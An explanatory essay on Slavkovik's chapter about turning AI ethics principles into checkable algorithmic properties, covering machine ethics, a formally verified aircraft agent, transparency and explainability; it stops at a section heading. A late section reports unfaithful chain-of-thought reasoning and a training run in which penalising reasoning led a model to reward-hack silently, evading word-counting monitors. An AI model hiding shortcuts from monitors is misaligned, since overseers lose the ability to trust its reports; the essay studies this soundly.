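# Marija Slavkovik's "Mythical Ethical Principles for AI and How to Attain Them"

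## The chapter, its readers and the principles it examines

"Mythical Ethical Principles for AI and How to Attain Them" is a 29-page tutorial by Marija Slavkovik, a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Bergen in Norway. It appeared in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Springer, 2023), a volume of lecture notes edited by Chetouani, Dignum and colleagues. Governments, companies and research bodies have published dozens of lists of principles for AI, and most of them ask for things like fairness and the avoidance of harm. But anyone who tries to build an ethical AI system finds that a word like "fairness" does not specify what to build or measure. Slavkovik wants students to learn how to turn such words into something a computer scientist can specify and check, and to notice when the result no longer matches what the word means.

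The chapter is a teaching text, with no experiments or proofs of theorems. Drawing on 83 references, Slavkovik collects definitions, separates ethical principles from properties of algorithms, and examines which principles each property helps or hinders. She does not explain the word "mythical" in her title.

### The Berlin school and its students

The volume grew out of the 18th European Advanced Course on AI (ACAI), a specialised course that the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) sponsors in odd-numbered years. HumaneAI-Net, an EU-funded network of research centres, universities and companies, organised the 2021 course with EurAI in Berlin from 11 to 15 October. COVID-19 restrictions limited the course to 60 places on site, with online broadcasting for everyone else, according to the call for participants, EurAI's *Registration for the European Advanced Course on AI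 (ACAI 2021)* (2021). Slightly more than 60 students came to Berlin and another 50 joined remotely, most of them doctoral students. The school ran 23 tutorials. Lecturers wrote up their tutorials, the organisers and a group of reviewers read the drafts, and the resulting book, edited by Chetouani and colleagues, has 21 chapters.

The theme that year was human-centred AI. In their opening chapter, Chetouani and colleagues report broad agreement that such AI should benefit humans and society, but much less agreement on what that requires technically. They doubt that anyone can translate "beneficial", as policymakers use the word, into concrete properties of a system in a complete, consistent and one-to-one way. Slavkovik's chapter addresses the same difficulty for ethics. It is the third of five chapters in the part on ethics, law and society, after an introduction to ethics by Guido Boella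 and Maurizio Mori and one to law by Mireille Hildebrandt and Arno De Bois. Those introductions may be why she spends little time on the history of ethics or on legislation.

Slavkovik writes primarily for students of computer science and AI who want to establish the ethical impact of their research and products, and also for graduate students considering research in AI ethics. Her stated learning outcomes cover both knowledge and skills. Students should become familiar with the ethical principles that bear on AI, and with the definitions and main problems of accountability, transparency, explainability, interpretability, fairness and privacy. They should also be able to appraise the ethics of an AI problem, know some of the core computer-science literature, and distinguish an ethically motivated property of a system from the extent to which the system satisfies an ethical principle. Most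 of the chapter is devoted to this last skill, which is the hardest.

Slavkovik lists no prerequisites, but she expects readers to know some computing, since she uses terms like "neural network" and "supervised machine learning" without explaining them. She doesn't expect them to know any philosophy. Her reading list gives a starting point or two for each topic: Maranke Wieringa's review of algorithmic accountability, Alan Winfield and colleagues on a proposed transparency standard, Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth on fairness in machine learning, and Tobias Matzner and Carsten Ochs on privacy. For people new to AI, she singles out a textbook chapter on bias and fairness by Kit Rodolfa and colleagues.

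### Slavkovik and the search for a common language

Slavkovik came to ethics from the study of group decisions. Her University of Bergen profile lists her expertise as collective reasoning, particularly judgment aggregation, the theory of combining several agents' judgments into one. She has worked on machine ethics since 2012, according to the biography for her talk *Good machines must be able to say no* at SETN 2026, the Greek AI conference, and she now tries to formalise ethical decisions that groups make together. By the time of the Berlin school, she had taught graduate courses on machine ethics and AI ethics for several years.

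Six months before Berlin she attended a three-day online symposium on how to implement AI ethics, and reported on it in AIhub's *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021). The more than 70 participants divided their conclusions into corporate, policy and research agendas. The corporate group found that organisations agree on guidelines but fail to apply them at every level or to the AI systems they buy. The policy group found a more basic problem, a lack of concepts for describing a system's ethical impact. Slavkovik's example is "transparency", which people use for a value that an algorithm should embody, a value they want in society, and the amount of information about a system that different regulators can inspect, so a lawyer and an engineer could both demand transparency and mean different things. She concluded that progress depends on noticing the different concepts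 behind a shared name, and wondered whether the field needs research groups that span faculties and are open to policymakers.

The chapter reads like an attempt to supply part of that missing vocabulary, and three terms carry most of the weight.

Slavkovik defines *AI ethics* as the sub-field of AI that tries to ensure that the technology does no ethical damage to individuals or society at any stage, from the first research to everyday use. Her standard is "non-negative", which means first that AI should not make things worse. She thinks the field arose because of a change in who builds and uses software. When an organisation commissioned an expert system in the 1990s, it knew who would enter the information and who would use the results, and could train both groups to watch for bias. That kind of control no longer works because anyone can now build or use such tools for any purpose.

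*Machine ethics* is narrower than AI ethics. Much of the work descends from a 2005 symposium, which described the field as concerned with "the behavior of machines towards human users and other machines". *Automating Moral Reasoning* (Slavkovik 2022), a companion tutorial for another school, divides it into a philosophical problem (whether machines should reason morally, and by which norms) and a computational one (how to make them do it). On Slavkovik's account, moral decisions differ from ordinary ones in whose interests count. Choosing dinner by price and distance is an ordinary decision, but it becomes a moral one if the person prefers meat and ranks the vegan dishes higher to spare animals. If a program decides on loans, a researcher in AI ethics may ask whether a rejected applicant can find out why, while a researcher in machine ethics asks whether the program itself could weigh the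 applicant's interests. Slavkovik notes that some people count machine ethics as a part of AI ethics and others do not.

The chapter leaves machine ethics almost entirely aside. In the abstract, Slavkovik asks what it means for an AI system to behave ethically, but she drops the question in the introduction because programs do not have agency in the standard philosophical sense. She asks instead how well the making and use of AI align with the values that a person or a society wants to uphold. This choice only limits the scope of the tutorial. In the abstract of a later seminar, ART-AI's *Machine Ethics with Marija Slavkovik* (2025), she still argues that people who hand decisions to computers make those computers moral arbiters, and that this is a strong reason to give computers some capacity for moral reasoning.

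An *ethical principle* is a general statement of what people ought to respect or promote. Slavkovik describes it more technically as part of a normative theory, a theory of how one ought to act, and says it serves to justify moral rules and decisions. It does not determine what to do in a given case. For example, two people who accept the principle "Avoid causing harm" can still disagree about whether a single verbal insult counts as harm.

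### Eighty-four guidelines

Lists of such principles for AI multiplied in the second half of the 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) produced the best-known survey of them. No database of these documents existed, so they searched in stages. They found 27 usable documents through four web pages that collected links, 28 through Google searches for phrases such as "ethical AI", 17 by following citations, and 12 by watching for new releases until 23 April 2019. Of these 84 documents, 88% had come out after 2016. Two researchers then coded the texts by hand and grouped the codes under eleven principles.

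Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. Justice and fairness followed with 68, then non-maleficence (the avoidance of harm) and responsibility with 60 each, and privacy with 47. Beneficence, the promotion of good, appeared in only 41, and solidarity in 6.

These figures give a partial picture of the field at one time. Jobin and colleagues could read documents in only five European languages. The United States and the United Kingdom together issued 34 of the 84, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The counts also measure how often a topic came up, which is a weak sign of agreement. "Justice and fairness", for instance, covers everything from unbiased data to the right to appeal against a decision. Jobin and colleagues found that issuers diverged on how to interpret the principles, why they matter, whom they bind and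 how to implement them. Some recommendations also conflict. Gathering larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but it is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their personal data.

### Mittelstadt's objection

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same 84 initiatives. He observed that the emerging consensus resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, and argued that those principles work in medicine because of supporting conditions that AI development lacks.

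- **Common aims.** Doctors share the goal of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient fiduciary duties, that is, duties to put the patient's interests first. Private AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their firms owe such duties to shareholders.
- **Professional history.** Medicine has built up its norms over centuries and revised them after disasters, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers come from many disciplines, and the codes of ethics in computing are short and theoretical.
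- **Methods of translation.** Ethics committees, licensing boards and a stock of reviewed cases turn medical principles into daily practice. Mittelstadt found no comparably proven methods in AI development.
- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. A programmer whom a professional body expels can generally go on programming.

Without these supports, he thinks, agreement on principles hides disagreement on substance. Philosophers call "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts because people can rationally and in good faith interpret them differently, and those interpretations lead to different requirements. The conflict appears only when somebody tries to apply the principle.

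Mittelstadt argues mostly by comparison with medicine, which may be an unusually demanding standard. His point about enforcement is better supported. He cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software professionals and students, and a meta-analysis in which codes changed behaviour only where organisations embedded and enforced them. His remark that AI had no unified regulatory framework is more dated, since the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and Hildebrandt and De Bois teach it in the chapter before Slavkovik's.

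Slavkovik cites neither this paper nor the survey by Jobin and colleagues, but she independently makes about half of Mittelstadt's complaint. She writes that beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice have no simple, exact and uniformly adopted definitions, and that identifying principles is not enough. She also warns of "ethics washing", in which developers adopt properties that sound ethical or are easy to satisfy but promote nothing of value. She says little about the other half of his complaint, which concerns employers' incentives and the missing profession. Her chapter offers help with translation, the third of his four gaps. Mittelstadt would be wary of that help too, because he fears that researchers will oversimplify old moral disputes to make them computable. Slavkovik guards against this by insisting that satisfying a property does not show that a system satisfies the principle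 behind it.

### Five principles, taken from elsewhere

Slavkovik bases her own list on Floridi and Cowls's *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). Floridi and Cowls worried that so many competing lists would create a "market for principles" in which organisations shop for the most appealing ones. They chose six recent documents on AI's effect on society as a whole, all from reputable bodies of at least national scope, including the Asilomar AI Principles and a House of Lords report. They found that the 47 principles in these documents all fit under five headings. Four are the principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy (people's power to decide for themselves) and justice. They added the fifth, explicability, for AI. It requires an answer to both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

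Six documents are a narrow base, and Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that all of them came from global initiatives or western liberal democracies. The various lists also overlap and draw on one another, so some of their convergence is borrowing. All six documents are among the 84 that Jobin and colleagues counted. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a synthesis of five principles, and its co-authors included Effy Vayena, who also co-wrote the survey, and Virginia Dignum, an editor of the Berlin volume. The European Commission's expert group then largely adopted that framework, and the group's guidelines influenced those of the OECD.

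Slavkovik gives little argument for choosing these five principles. She says that Floridi and Cowls identify them as the most relevant to AI and that the four older ones appear on philosophers' short-lists more often than others. In her summary, she concedes that this is one opinion, which the field should keep reassessing. That seems reasonable for a tutorial, because students need a short list to work with and can ask the same questions about a different one. She also notes that freedom, a common principle in moral philosophy that is missing from the list, "takes a backseat" to autonomy, perhaps because AI systems cannot yet constrain people directly, though they can influence what people want.

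Slavkovik differs from the guidelines more in how she classifies principles than in which ones she selects. Of the five most common principles in the survey, she treats only justice and non-maleficence as principles. She classes transparency and privacy as algorithmic properties, along with fairness, explainability, interpretability and accountability, and says responsibility belongs to people. Jobin and colleagues provide support for reclassifying transparency, citing the view that it is not an ethical principle in itself but a condition that can enable or impair others. Slavkovik asks her students to distinguish principles from properties, but her scheme places accountability in both categories, since it is one of the six properties and also half of the principle of explicability.

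## Turning an ethical principle into a property that can be checked

Slavkovik opens her abstract with two questions: what ethical impact can an AI system have, and what does it mean for such a system to behave ethically? Without answers, she thinks, people will struggle to identify the values they want AI to uphold. Although she soon sets the second question aside, she keeps the programme that she draws from the pair. Slavkovik wants researchers to interpret an abstract principle from moral philosophy as an algorithmic property, a feature of an algorithm that they can state formally and check. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

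1. Naming the right principles is not enough. People also have to define them in a way that is operational.
2. A system satisfies a principle to some degree. Two actions can both do good while one does more good than the other.
3. That degree is very hard to measure directly.
4. Researchers can instead define and study properties of algorithms that they are able to ascertain.
5. Such a property has ethical value only through the principles it serves, so researchers must keep track of which properties advance or hinder which principles.

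It is difficult to dispute that principles come in degrees and that the degrees are hard to measure, but the claim that researchers can ascertain the properties is less convincing. Slavkovik's examples of well-defined properties are the number of times a loop runs and the amount of memory an algorithm uses. She says that accountability, transparency and fairness are not well defined, and in her summary she describes algorithmic properties as a "collection of approaches rather than well defined parameters". Most of the properties she discusses therefore do not meet the standard in her abstract.

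The last step is also difficult, because nobody can measure whether a property advances a principle without being able to measure how far a system satisfies that principle. Slavkovik instead argues for these connections. For instance, she says that privacy supports autonomy because people under unwanted scrutiny cannot choose freely. That is plausible, but a reader who doubts it cannot check it by measurement.

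### What "operational" means

Slavkovik asks researchers to define principles so that they become operational, "or at least understand what operational means here", but she never defines "operational" herself. She comes closest when she describes the goal as a property that people can specify formally and measure, or implement in a computer.

In her 2022 tutorial on machine ethics, Slavkovik says that the philosopher James Moor did not mean his classification of moral machines to be operational. One of his categories covers machines that affect people's lives for better or worse, and she finds it very hard to say which machines belong in it. A mobile phone, for example, helps the police solve crimes but also makes surveillance easier. This also suggests that she calls a definition operational if people can apply it to a particular case and get an answer. The chapter does not explain the word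 "mythical" in its title. It may be a joke about principles that everyone describes but nobody has defined precisely, though this is a guess.

### Specifying, measuring and building in

The phrase "formally specified and measured or computationally implemented" covers three different jobs.

*Specifying* a principle means stating exactly what would satisfy it. The chapter reproduces a table in which Basl, Sandler and Tiell break justice into twelve narrower principles. One of them, "just deserts", is that people's outcomes should reflect their efforts, while another is that policies should put the most vulnerable people first. Someone designing a program to award scholarships may have to choose between these before writing any code. Specification therefore exposes the kind of moral disagreement that Mittelstadt says general principles conceal. Slavkovik adds that nobody has worked out the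 other principles for AI to the same extent.

Privacy is the clearest example of *measuring*. One established measure is k-anonymity. A table of personal data is k-anonymous if each person in it shares their identifying details, such as age, sex and postcode, with at least k − 1 others. A computer can check this by counting rows. But k-anonymity doesn't always keep sensitive information private. If a table of patients includes ten women of the same age and postcode, and all ten have depression, their records meet the standard for k = 10, but anyone who knows that one of these women is in the table can learn her diagnosis.

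Slavkovik also worries about patterns in data. For example, someone whose browsing history resembles that of women with depression may lose opportunities even if she isn't depressed. Hiding names does little to prevent this. Slavkovik also notes that k-anonymity is a property of data sets, not algorithms, and concedes that privacy may not be an algorithmic property at all.

*Building in* a principle means making it part of how a system chooses. According to *Engineering Moral Machines*, a seminar report by Fisher, List, Slavkovik and colleagues, philosophers have to formalise ethics in a way that suits machines, and computer scientists and roboticists have to implement it.

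Moor sorts the agents they might end up with into four kinds. An *ethical impact agent*, such as the phone, affects people but makes no moral decisions. An *implicit ethical agent* behaves acceptably because its designers ruled out bad options or evaluated the options in advance. An *explicit ethical agent* can work out for itself whether one option is more ethical than another, though it still relies heavily on information from its designers. A *full ethical agent* understands its situation and makes moral decisions entirely on its own.

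Implicit and explicit agents are difficult to tell apart without inspecting their programs. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) therefore proposed refining the distinction using autonomy, a machine's capacity to act without human control. In their version, both kinds of agent can recognise that a situation calls for a moral decision. An implicit agent then defers to a human operator or to information that people have supplied, while an explicit agent uses whatever autonomy it has to decide. Slavkovik's 2025 lecture slides, *Machine ethics*, compare an implicit agent to a prisoner, whose surroundings limit what he can do, and an explicit agent to a person who can tell right from wrong after some guidance.

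Engineers can build either kind top-down, from a moral theory, or bottom-up, from examples of right and wrong. In her 2022 tutorial, Slavkovik favours the top-down route for testing because the machine's choices can be compared with the theory. Learning from examples avoids the need to choose a theory, but the machine may learn something that people do not recognise as moral. Her example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users to post offensive messages.

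### An aircraft without brakes

The chapter gives no worked example of a principle built into a machine, but Slavkovik's own research does. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), including Slavkovik, describe a decision-making program that follows a ranked list of ethical principles, and prove a property of its choices. NORA, a Norwegian AI research consortium, named the paper "Publication of the Decade" in 2024, according to the University of Bergen's *Awarded for the AI research article of the decade*.

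The same four researchers had set out the method in 2013. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, considers an uncrewed civilian aircraft controlled by a *BDI agent*, a program organised around beliefs (its information about the world, which may be wrong), desires (its long-term aims) and intentions (the aims it is currently pursuing). Programmers write its ordinary plans in advance and verify them against the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. The ethical reasoning starts only when the agent has no plan left or its plan is not working. The agent then requests new options from a separate planning system, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate.

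*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains that many designs for ethical machines include a "governor" that assesses the options and removes unacceptable ones. A governor that only prohibits is of little use when every option is bad. The 2013 design allows the agent to violate a concern if the alternatives are worse, so it has to rank the concerns. From least to most serious, the general ranking is damaging property, damaging the aircraft itself, harming animals and harming people. Programmers then adapt the ranking to each phase of flight, since moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air.

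In one scenario, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Runway lights are on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three options. A higher rank means a more serious violation.

| Option | What it puts at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, runway lights | 1 and 2 |
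| Turn right | Own aircraft, a person | 1 and 3 |
| Continue straight on | A crewed aircraft | 4 |

The agent compares the most serious concern that each option violates. If two options tie, it prefers the one with fewer violations at that rank, and if they still tie, it compares the lower ranks. Here the worst violations have ranks 2, 3 and 4, so it turns left. If it had simply counted violations, it would have gone straight on, because that option endangers only one thing.

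The ranking can also put ethics above regulations. In another scenario, a second aircraft approaches head-on, and the policy ranks breaking two Rules of the Air as less serious than a collision.

### What the proof covers

In the 2016 version, as *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) summarises it, an ethical principle is a finite set of formulae in propositional logic, the logic of simple true-or-false statements, and an ethical policy puts those formulae in order. Dennis and colleagues then use *model checking*, in which a computer explores the states that a program can reach and looks for any that break a stated requirement. Here the requirement is roughly that whenever the agent carries out a plan, no other available plan is more ethical according to the agent's policy. They report being able to verify that the agent meets this requirement "to the best of its beliefs".

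Such a proof is stronger than a series of successful tests, which might miss a rare case. But it shows only that the system obeys a policy, and it depends on several things it does not cover.

- **The ranking.** The checker would approve an agent that faithfully followed a terrible policy. Even the sensible policies here involve debatable choices. The general list treats damage to property as less serious than damage to the aircraft, while the runway scenario reverses the two.
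- **The agent's information.** An agent that has not detected the airport worker can turn right and still satisfy the requirement.
- **The planner.** The agent relies on the planner's options and labels. In the runway scenario, the entry for turning right omits the runway lights on that side. This makes no difference to the choice, but the agent would be equally unable to notice an omission that did.
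- **Normal operation.** Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, say that they assumed the system's ordinary behaviour to be ethical, with other testing or verification to guarantee it.

The 2013 design also records only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. If the planner flags even a remote chance of hitting a person, the agent will wreck itself and the runway lights to avoid it. Slavkovik says in the chapter that satisfying a principle is not a yes-or-no matter, yet this agent treats it as one. This simplification makes the agent's choice easier to verify, but it ignores differences of degree that a human pilot would consider.

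Under Moor's scheme, the aircraft is near the border between implicit and explicit agents. Dennis and Fisher present its reasoning as explicit, and it does compare the plans itself. But people chose the ranking, and the plans it receives are already labelled with what is wrong with them.

Other researchers have since brought formal verification closer to the systems the chapter discusses. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Priya and Rao have applied a logic of obligation and time to loan-prediction programs and to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They evaluated the approach with automated theorem proving.

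### Does ethics belong to the algorithm?

Some researchers would say that all of this examines the wrong object. In the chapter after Slavkovik's, *Operationalising AI Ethics*, Methnani, Brännström and Theodorou argue that an AI system is part of a *socio-technical system*, which includes the people and organisations around it. The same value can require different things in different settings. Fairness, for instance, may mean equal opportunity to one group and equal outcomes to another. They reject treating ethics as a checklist that a company completes once and forgets, and they think trust in AI should come from trust in the whole socio-technical system.

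Their students practise on an invented Swedish company, founded by army veterans, whose hiring program has passed its internal tests. Each student takes a role, such as chief technical officer or activist for under-represented groups, and they discuss which ethical requirements matter most. The activist, who neither uses the program nor benefits from it, speaks for people who may be affected by it but could easily be left out of a test of the software alone.

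Slavkovik gives a good example for their side. A route finder may send traffic down a residential street because few cars are parked there, and children can then no longer play in the street. The program has found a quick route, as its designers intended, but it has harmed people who never used it. Checking the program's accuracy would not detect this harm.

She would probably accept much of this objection, since her discussion of beneficence and non-maleficence says that evaluating a system means identifying the stakeholders it affects. Methnani and her co-authors want people to audit and verify compliance with ethical and legal values, and an auditor needs something definite to check. The two chapters are compatible if the social inquiry comes first and determines which properties matter. The objection is much stronger against a developer who picks a convenient property and treats the ethical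 question as settled.

### The cost of moral calculation

A different objection, from within computer science, is that even a perfectly specified moral theory may require more calculation than any machine can do in time. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) formalise several ethical principles for planning systems, including utilitarianism, deontology and three versions of "do no harm", and analyse the computational problem of checking a plan against each.

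What has to be checked depends on the principle. A simple deontological rule requires each action to be permissible in itself, so a plan with ten steps needs ten checks. Utilitarianism requires the best overall consequences, so checking a plan means comparing its outcome with those of its alternatives. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2³⁰ possible states, more than a billion, and each further fact doubles the number. Clever methods can avoid examining most of these states in many cases, but possibly not in all.

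Slavkovik gives a partial reply in her 2022 tutorial. She does not expect machines to implement a moral theory completely, because every theory has dilemmas in which it gives people no satisfactory answer either. She mentions rule-utilitarianism, in which people follow rules that usually have good consequences, since they cannot always assess each act. A machine could do the same, but it would sometimes follow a rule when breaking it would be better.

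The uncrewed aircraft avoids most of the work because it compares only a handful of plans, but somebody still has to generate those plans and predict what each one endangers. For the 2013 prototype, the researchers wrote the planners' outputs by hand for each scenario, so it offers little evidence that generating plans and predicting their dangers is feasible. This objection applies mainly to machines that reason about ethics, and much less to measurement, since checking a property like k-anonymity takes little more than counting.

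### Who decides

In her later lectures, Slavkovik gives more attention to where the moral standard comes from. Her 2025 slides show a problem and morally relevant information entering a "moral decision algorithm", which produces a moral solution. She surrounds this with questions about what is moral and what standards machines should follow, and writes "Who decides?" twice.

One of her examples is whether to censor a historical photograph of a naked child. An algorithm would have to identify the relevant factors, evaluate each option and attach moral qualities such as harm or fidelity to it. It would then have to make the options comparable, perhaps with numbers. Another slide gives three options scores of 7, 3 and 0, alongside descriptions such as "harms privacy" and "increases safety". To assign these scores, somebody had to decide how much privacy is worth relative to safety. The ranks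 in the aircraft example also contain an unstated decision of this kind. Slavkovik concludes that moral decisions need to be explainable, justifiable and verifiable, and that the field has many ad hoc approaches and no systematic development.

She adds that engineers can change a machine's environment as well as the machine. In TekLab's 2019 interview *People know when to break the rules, but machines don't*, she describes how factories kept powerful robots in separate areas that only trained staff could enter. Such a robot needs little moral judgement. In the 2026 version of her lecture, also called *Machine ethics*, Slavkovik asks how to get machines to exist in society, and lists law, infrastructure, technology and business.

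Asked "Who decides?" in the TekLab interview, Slavkovik said that everyone affected by the decisions should have a say. With Beishui Liao and Leendert van der Torre, she had proposed a design, named after Jiminy Cricket, that uses formal argumentation to reach agreements among the moral views of a system's stakeholders. A ranking produced this way would be more legitimate than one based on a programmer's preference.

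Dennis and Fisher (2024), two of Slavkovik's co-authors on the aircraft paper, argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that eliciting values from stakeholders cannot by itself guarantee that a machine ethics system is correct. They note that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and they call for a more systematic account of the properties such a system should have.

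## Transparency, explainability and accountability

Three of Slavkovik's properties concern what people can find out about a system and whom they can hold responsible for it. Suppose a bank's program refuses someone a loan. The bank is transparent if it gives the right kind of information about the program to the people who need it. The refusal is explainable if the bank can tell the applicant, in terms she can understand, why the program turned her down. The bank is accountable if it must answer for the refusal to somebody who can judge its conduct and impose consequences.

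Slavkovik distinguishes the three similarly in her 2022 tutorial, in one sentence each. In the chapter she doesn't expect to settle the distinctions for good, but she connects the three concepts. Accountability is a relationship in which one party owes another an account. Transparency concerns which information the account should contain, and explainability concerns how to extract that information from the program. In the loan case, the people involved need quite different accounts.

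| | Information about the program | Explanation | Someone to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | That a program made the decision, and which data about her it used | Which facts counted against her, and what would change the result | A person who can correct a mistake |
| Bank's engineers | Code, training data and a record of past changes | How these inputs led to this output, so that they can find faults | Clear authority to change the program, and a duty to reply to questions |
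| Regulator | Test results and records of many decisions | What generally separates refused applicants from successful ones | Power to question the bank and penalise it |

### Transparent to whom?

Slavkovik explains transparency by contrasting a black box, which people know only by its inputs and outputs, with a glass box, whose workings they can inspect completely. She doesn't think every system should be a glass box. A pocket calculator is a black box to nearly everyone who uses it, but anyone can check its sums, and the circuit diagrams would help only someone who wanted to build another or use it differently. A loan program is harder to justify as a black box, because the applicant has no independent way to work out the right answer.

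She defines transparency as the availability of information that lets a *forum*, the audience to whom somebody owes an account, monitor how an algorithm works or performs. She also quotes a more demanding definition by Alan Winfield and colleagues, who require the information to be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and in a form the recipient can understand. If the applicant is not a programmer, a bank that sent her its source code would fail the last condition.

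Winfield and colleagues built their definition into a proposed standard, IEEE P7001. It distinguishes five groups: end users, wider society, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group it sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5, which specify how much and what kind of information the group should have. This is the most operational part of the chapter's discussion, since an assessor could check whether a bank has supplied the information a given level requires.

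Yet Slavkovik also writes that transparency is hard to quantify and subjective, because the forum has to be satisfied with what it receives. The two statements are compatible if the levels measure what the bank provides and a survey or interview, for example, measures what the applicant understood. Neither measurement would establish that the bank is being honest in the information it provides.

Some obstacles remain even when a bank is willing to disclose everything. Slavkovik quotes David Lazer, who argues that reading a social platform's code would reveal little, because the platform's behaviour emerges from the interplay between many algorithms and their users. Neural networks do not solve a task by the steps a person would take, so an engineer with a complete list of a network's internal numbers may still learn very little about why it refused a particular applicant.

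The European Commission's expert group instead treats explainability as one of three parts of transparency, along with traceability and communication. Traceability would require the bank to keep a record of the data and processes behind the refusal. Communication would require it to tell the applicant that she is dealing with an AI system and how accurate that system is.

Slavkovik also points out that openness doesn't make conduct ethical. A bank could publish a rule that it refuses everyone from a certain district. Disclosure also doesn't help much if the bank buries it. Slavkovik warns that a company can formally comply with a requirement to inform people and still defeat it through "dark patterns", interface designs that manipulate users towards particular choices.

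### Explaining one refusal

The name "explainable AI" comes from a programme that DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, started in 2017, although the work is older. Slavkovik describes its engineering problem as automatically generating a justification for why an algorithm gave one output and not another. She separates this from interpretability, which concerns whether a specific stakeholder understands the result. Under this distinction, which she admits is counter-intuitive, explainability produces information and interpretability turns it into explanations, so an applicant who asks for an explanation needs both.

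An explanation can be local or global. "Why did my loan not get approved?" asks for a local explanation, of a single decision, while a regulator who wants to know what successful applicants have in common needs a global one. Slavkovik also sorts explanations by the kind of question they answer, and a small invented example makes the differences clearer. Suppose that the bank scores applicants by the formula

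score = 2 × income − 3 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands of euros, and grants a loan at a score of 50 or more. An applicant who earns €40,000 and owes €15,000 scores 80 − 45 = 35, so the program refuses her.

- An *attributive* explanation identifies the reasons for the decision. Her debt cost her 45 points.
- A *contrastive* explanation compares her case with one that went the other way. A successful applicant had the same income but owed only €8,000, and scored 56.
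- A *counterfactual* explanation describes how a difference in her case would have affected the decision. With €7,500 more income, the bank would have granted the loan.
- An *actionable* explanation describes what she could change to get the result she wants. If she repays €5,000 of her debt, she will qualify.

Counterfactual and actionable explanations overlap, but a counterfactual explanation can be true without giving the person anything she can act on. If the formula also included age, the bank might truthfully tell her that she would have succeeded if she were ten years younger. Slavkovik argues that both kinds of explanation support autonomy in particular, because they help people find their own way to a goal. They can also show people which decisions they have no power to affect.

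She adds that an actionable explanation should identify the least drastic change, or the smallest number of features to change. Somebody has to decide what "drastic" means before an engineer can specify this. Repaying €5,000 is a smaller change in euros than earning €7,500 more, but a larger one proportionally, because the applicant's debt would fall by a third while her income would rise by only 19%. Neither measure takes account of whether she can get a pay rise.

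The great advantage of counterfactual explanations is that other people can check them. A regulator with access to the program can enter an income of €47,500, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes. But a correct counterfactual does not show that the bank is right to penalise debt so heavily, or guarantee that the formula will be the same when the applicant reapplies.

With a formula this simple, the bank can read the explanation directly from the program. For a neural network, it usually needs a *post-hoc* method, which interprets the program indirectly. LIME, the best-known example in the chapter, builds a simpler model (a "surrogate") that approximates the complicated one and uses it to identify which features of a case influenced the decision. Slavkovik notes that LIME could help explain to an applicant why the bank refused her, but not what refused applicants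 have in common. No single method supplies every type of explanation. A surrogate is only an approximation, so the explanation it produces can be clear but wrong about the original program.

### When written reasoning hides a shortcut

Since Slavkovik wrote the chapter, it has become common for language models to produce a passage of written reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This passage can look like an explanation of the answer, but it may not be a direct account of why the model gave it.

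Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested that reading by asking models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the models were already biased towards "yes" or "no" and then produced an argument to fit. The rate of these contradictory answers reached 13% for some models in commercial use, but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode on. All of these models are now old. The low rates are encouraging, though they measure only one way reasoning can mislead.

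Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which training itself made written reasoning less informative. The behaviour at issue is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut that its trainers did not intend. In one training run, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

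- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the model's solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. This was a small run outside any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the episode as an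 example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The result supports Winfield's definition over a simple count of disclosures, because the information was no longer honest about causes but was just as available and readable. In the loan example, if a bank trained its program never to mention an applicant's postcode in its explanations, the program might learn to omit the postcode there while still using it in the decision. Changing the postcode and running the application again might expose this, but reading more explanations would not.

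### Who answers for the decision

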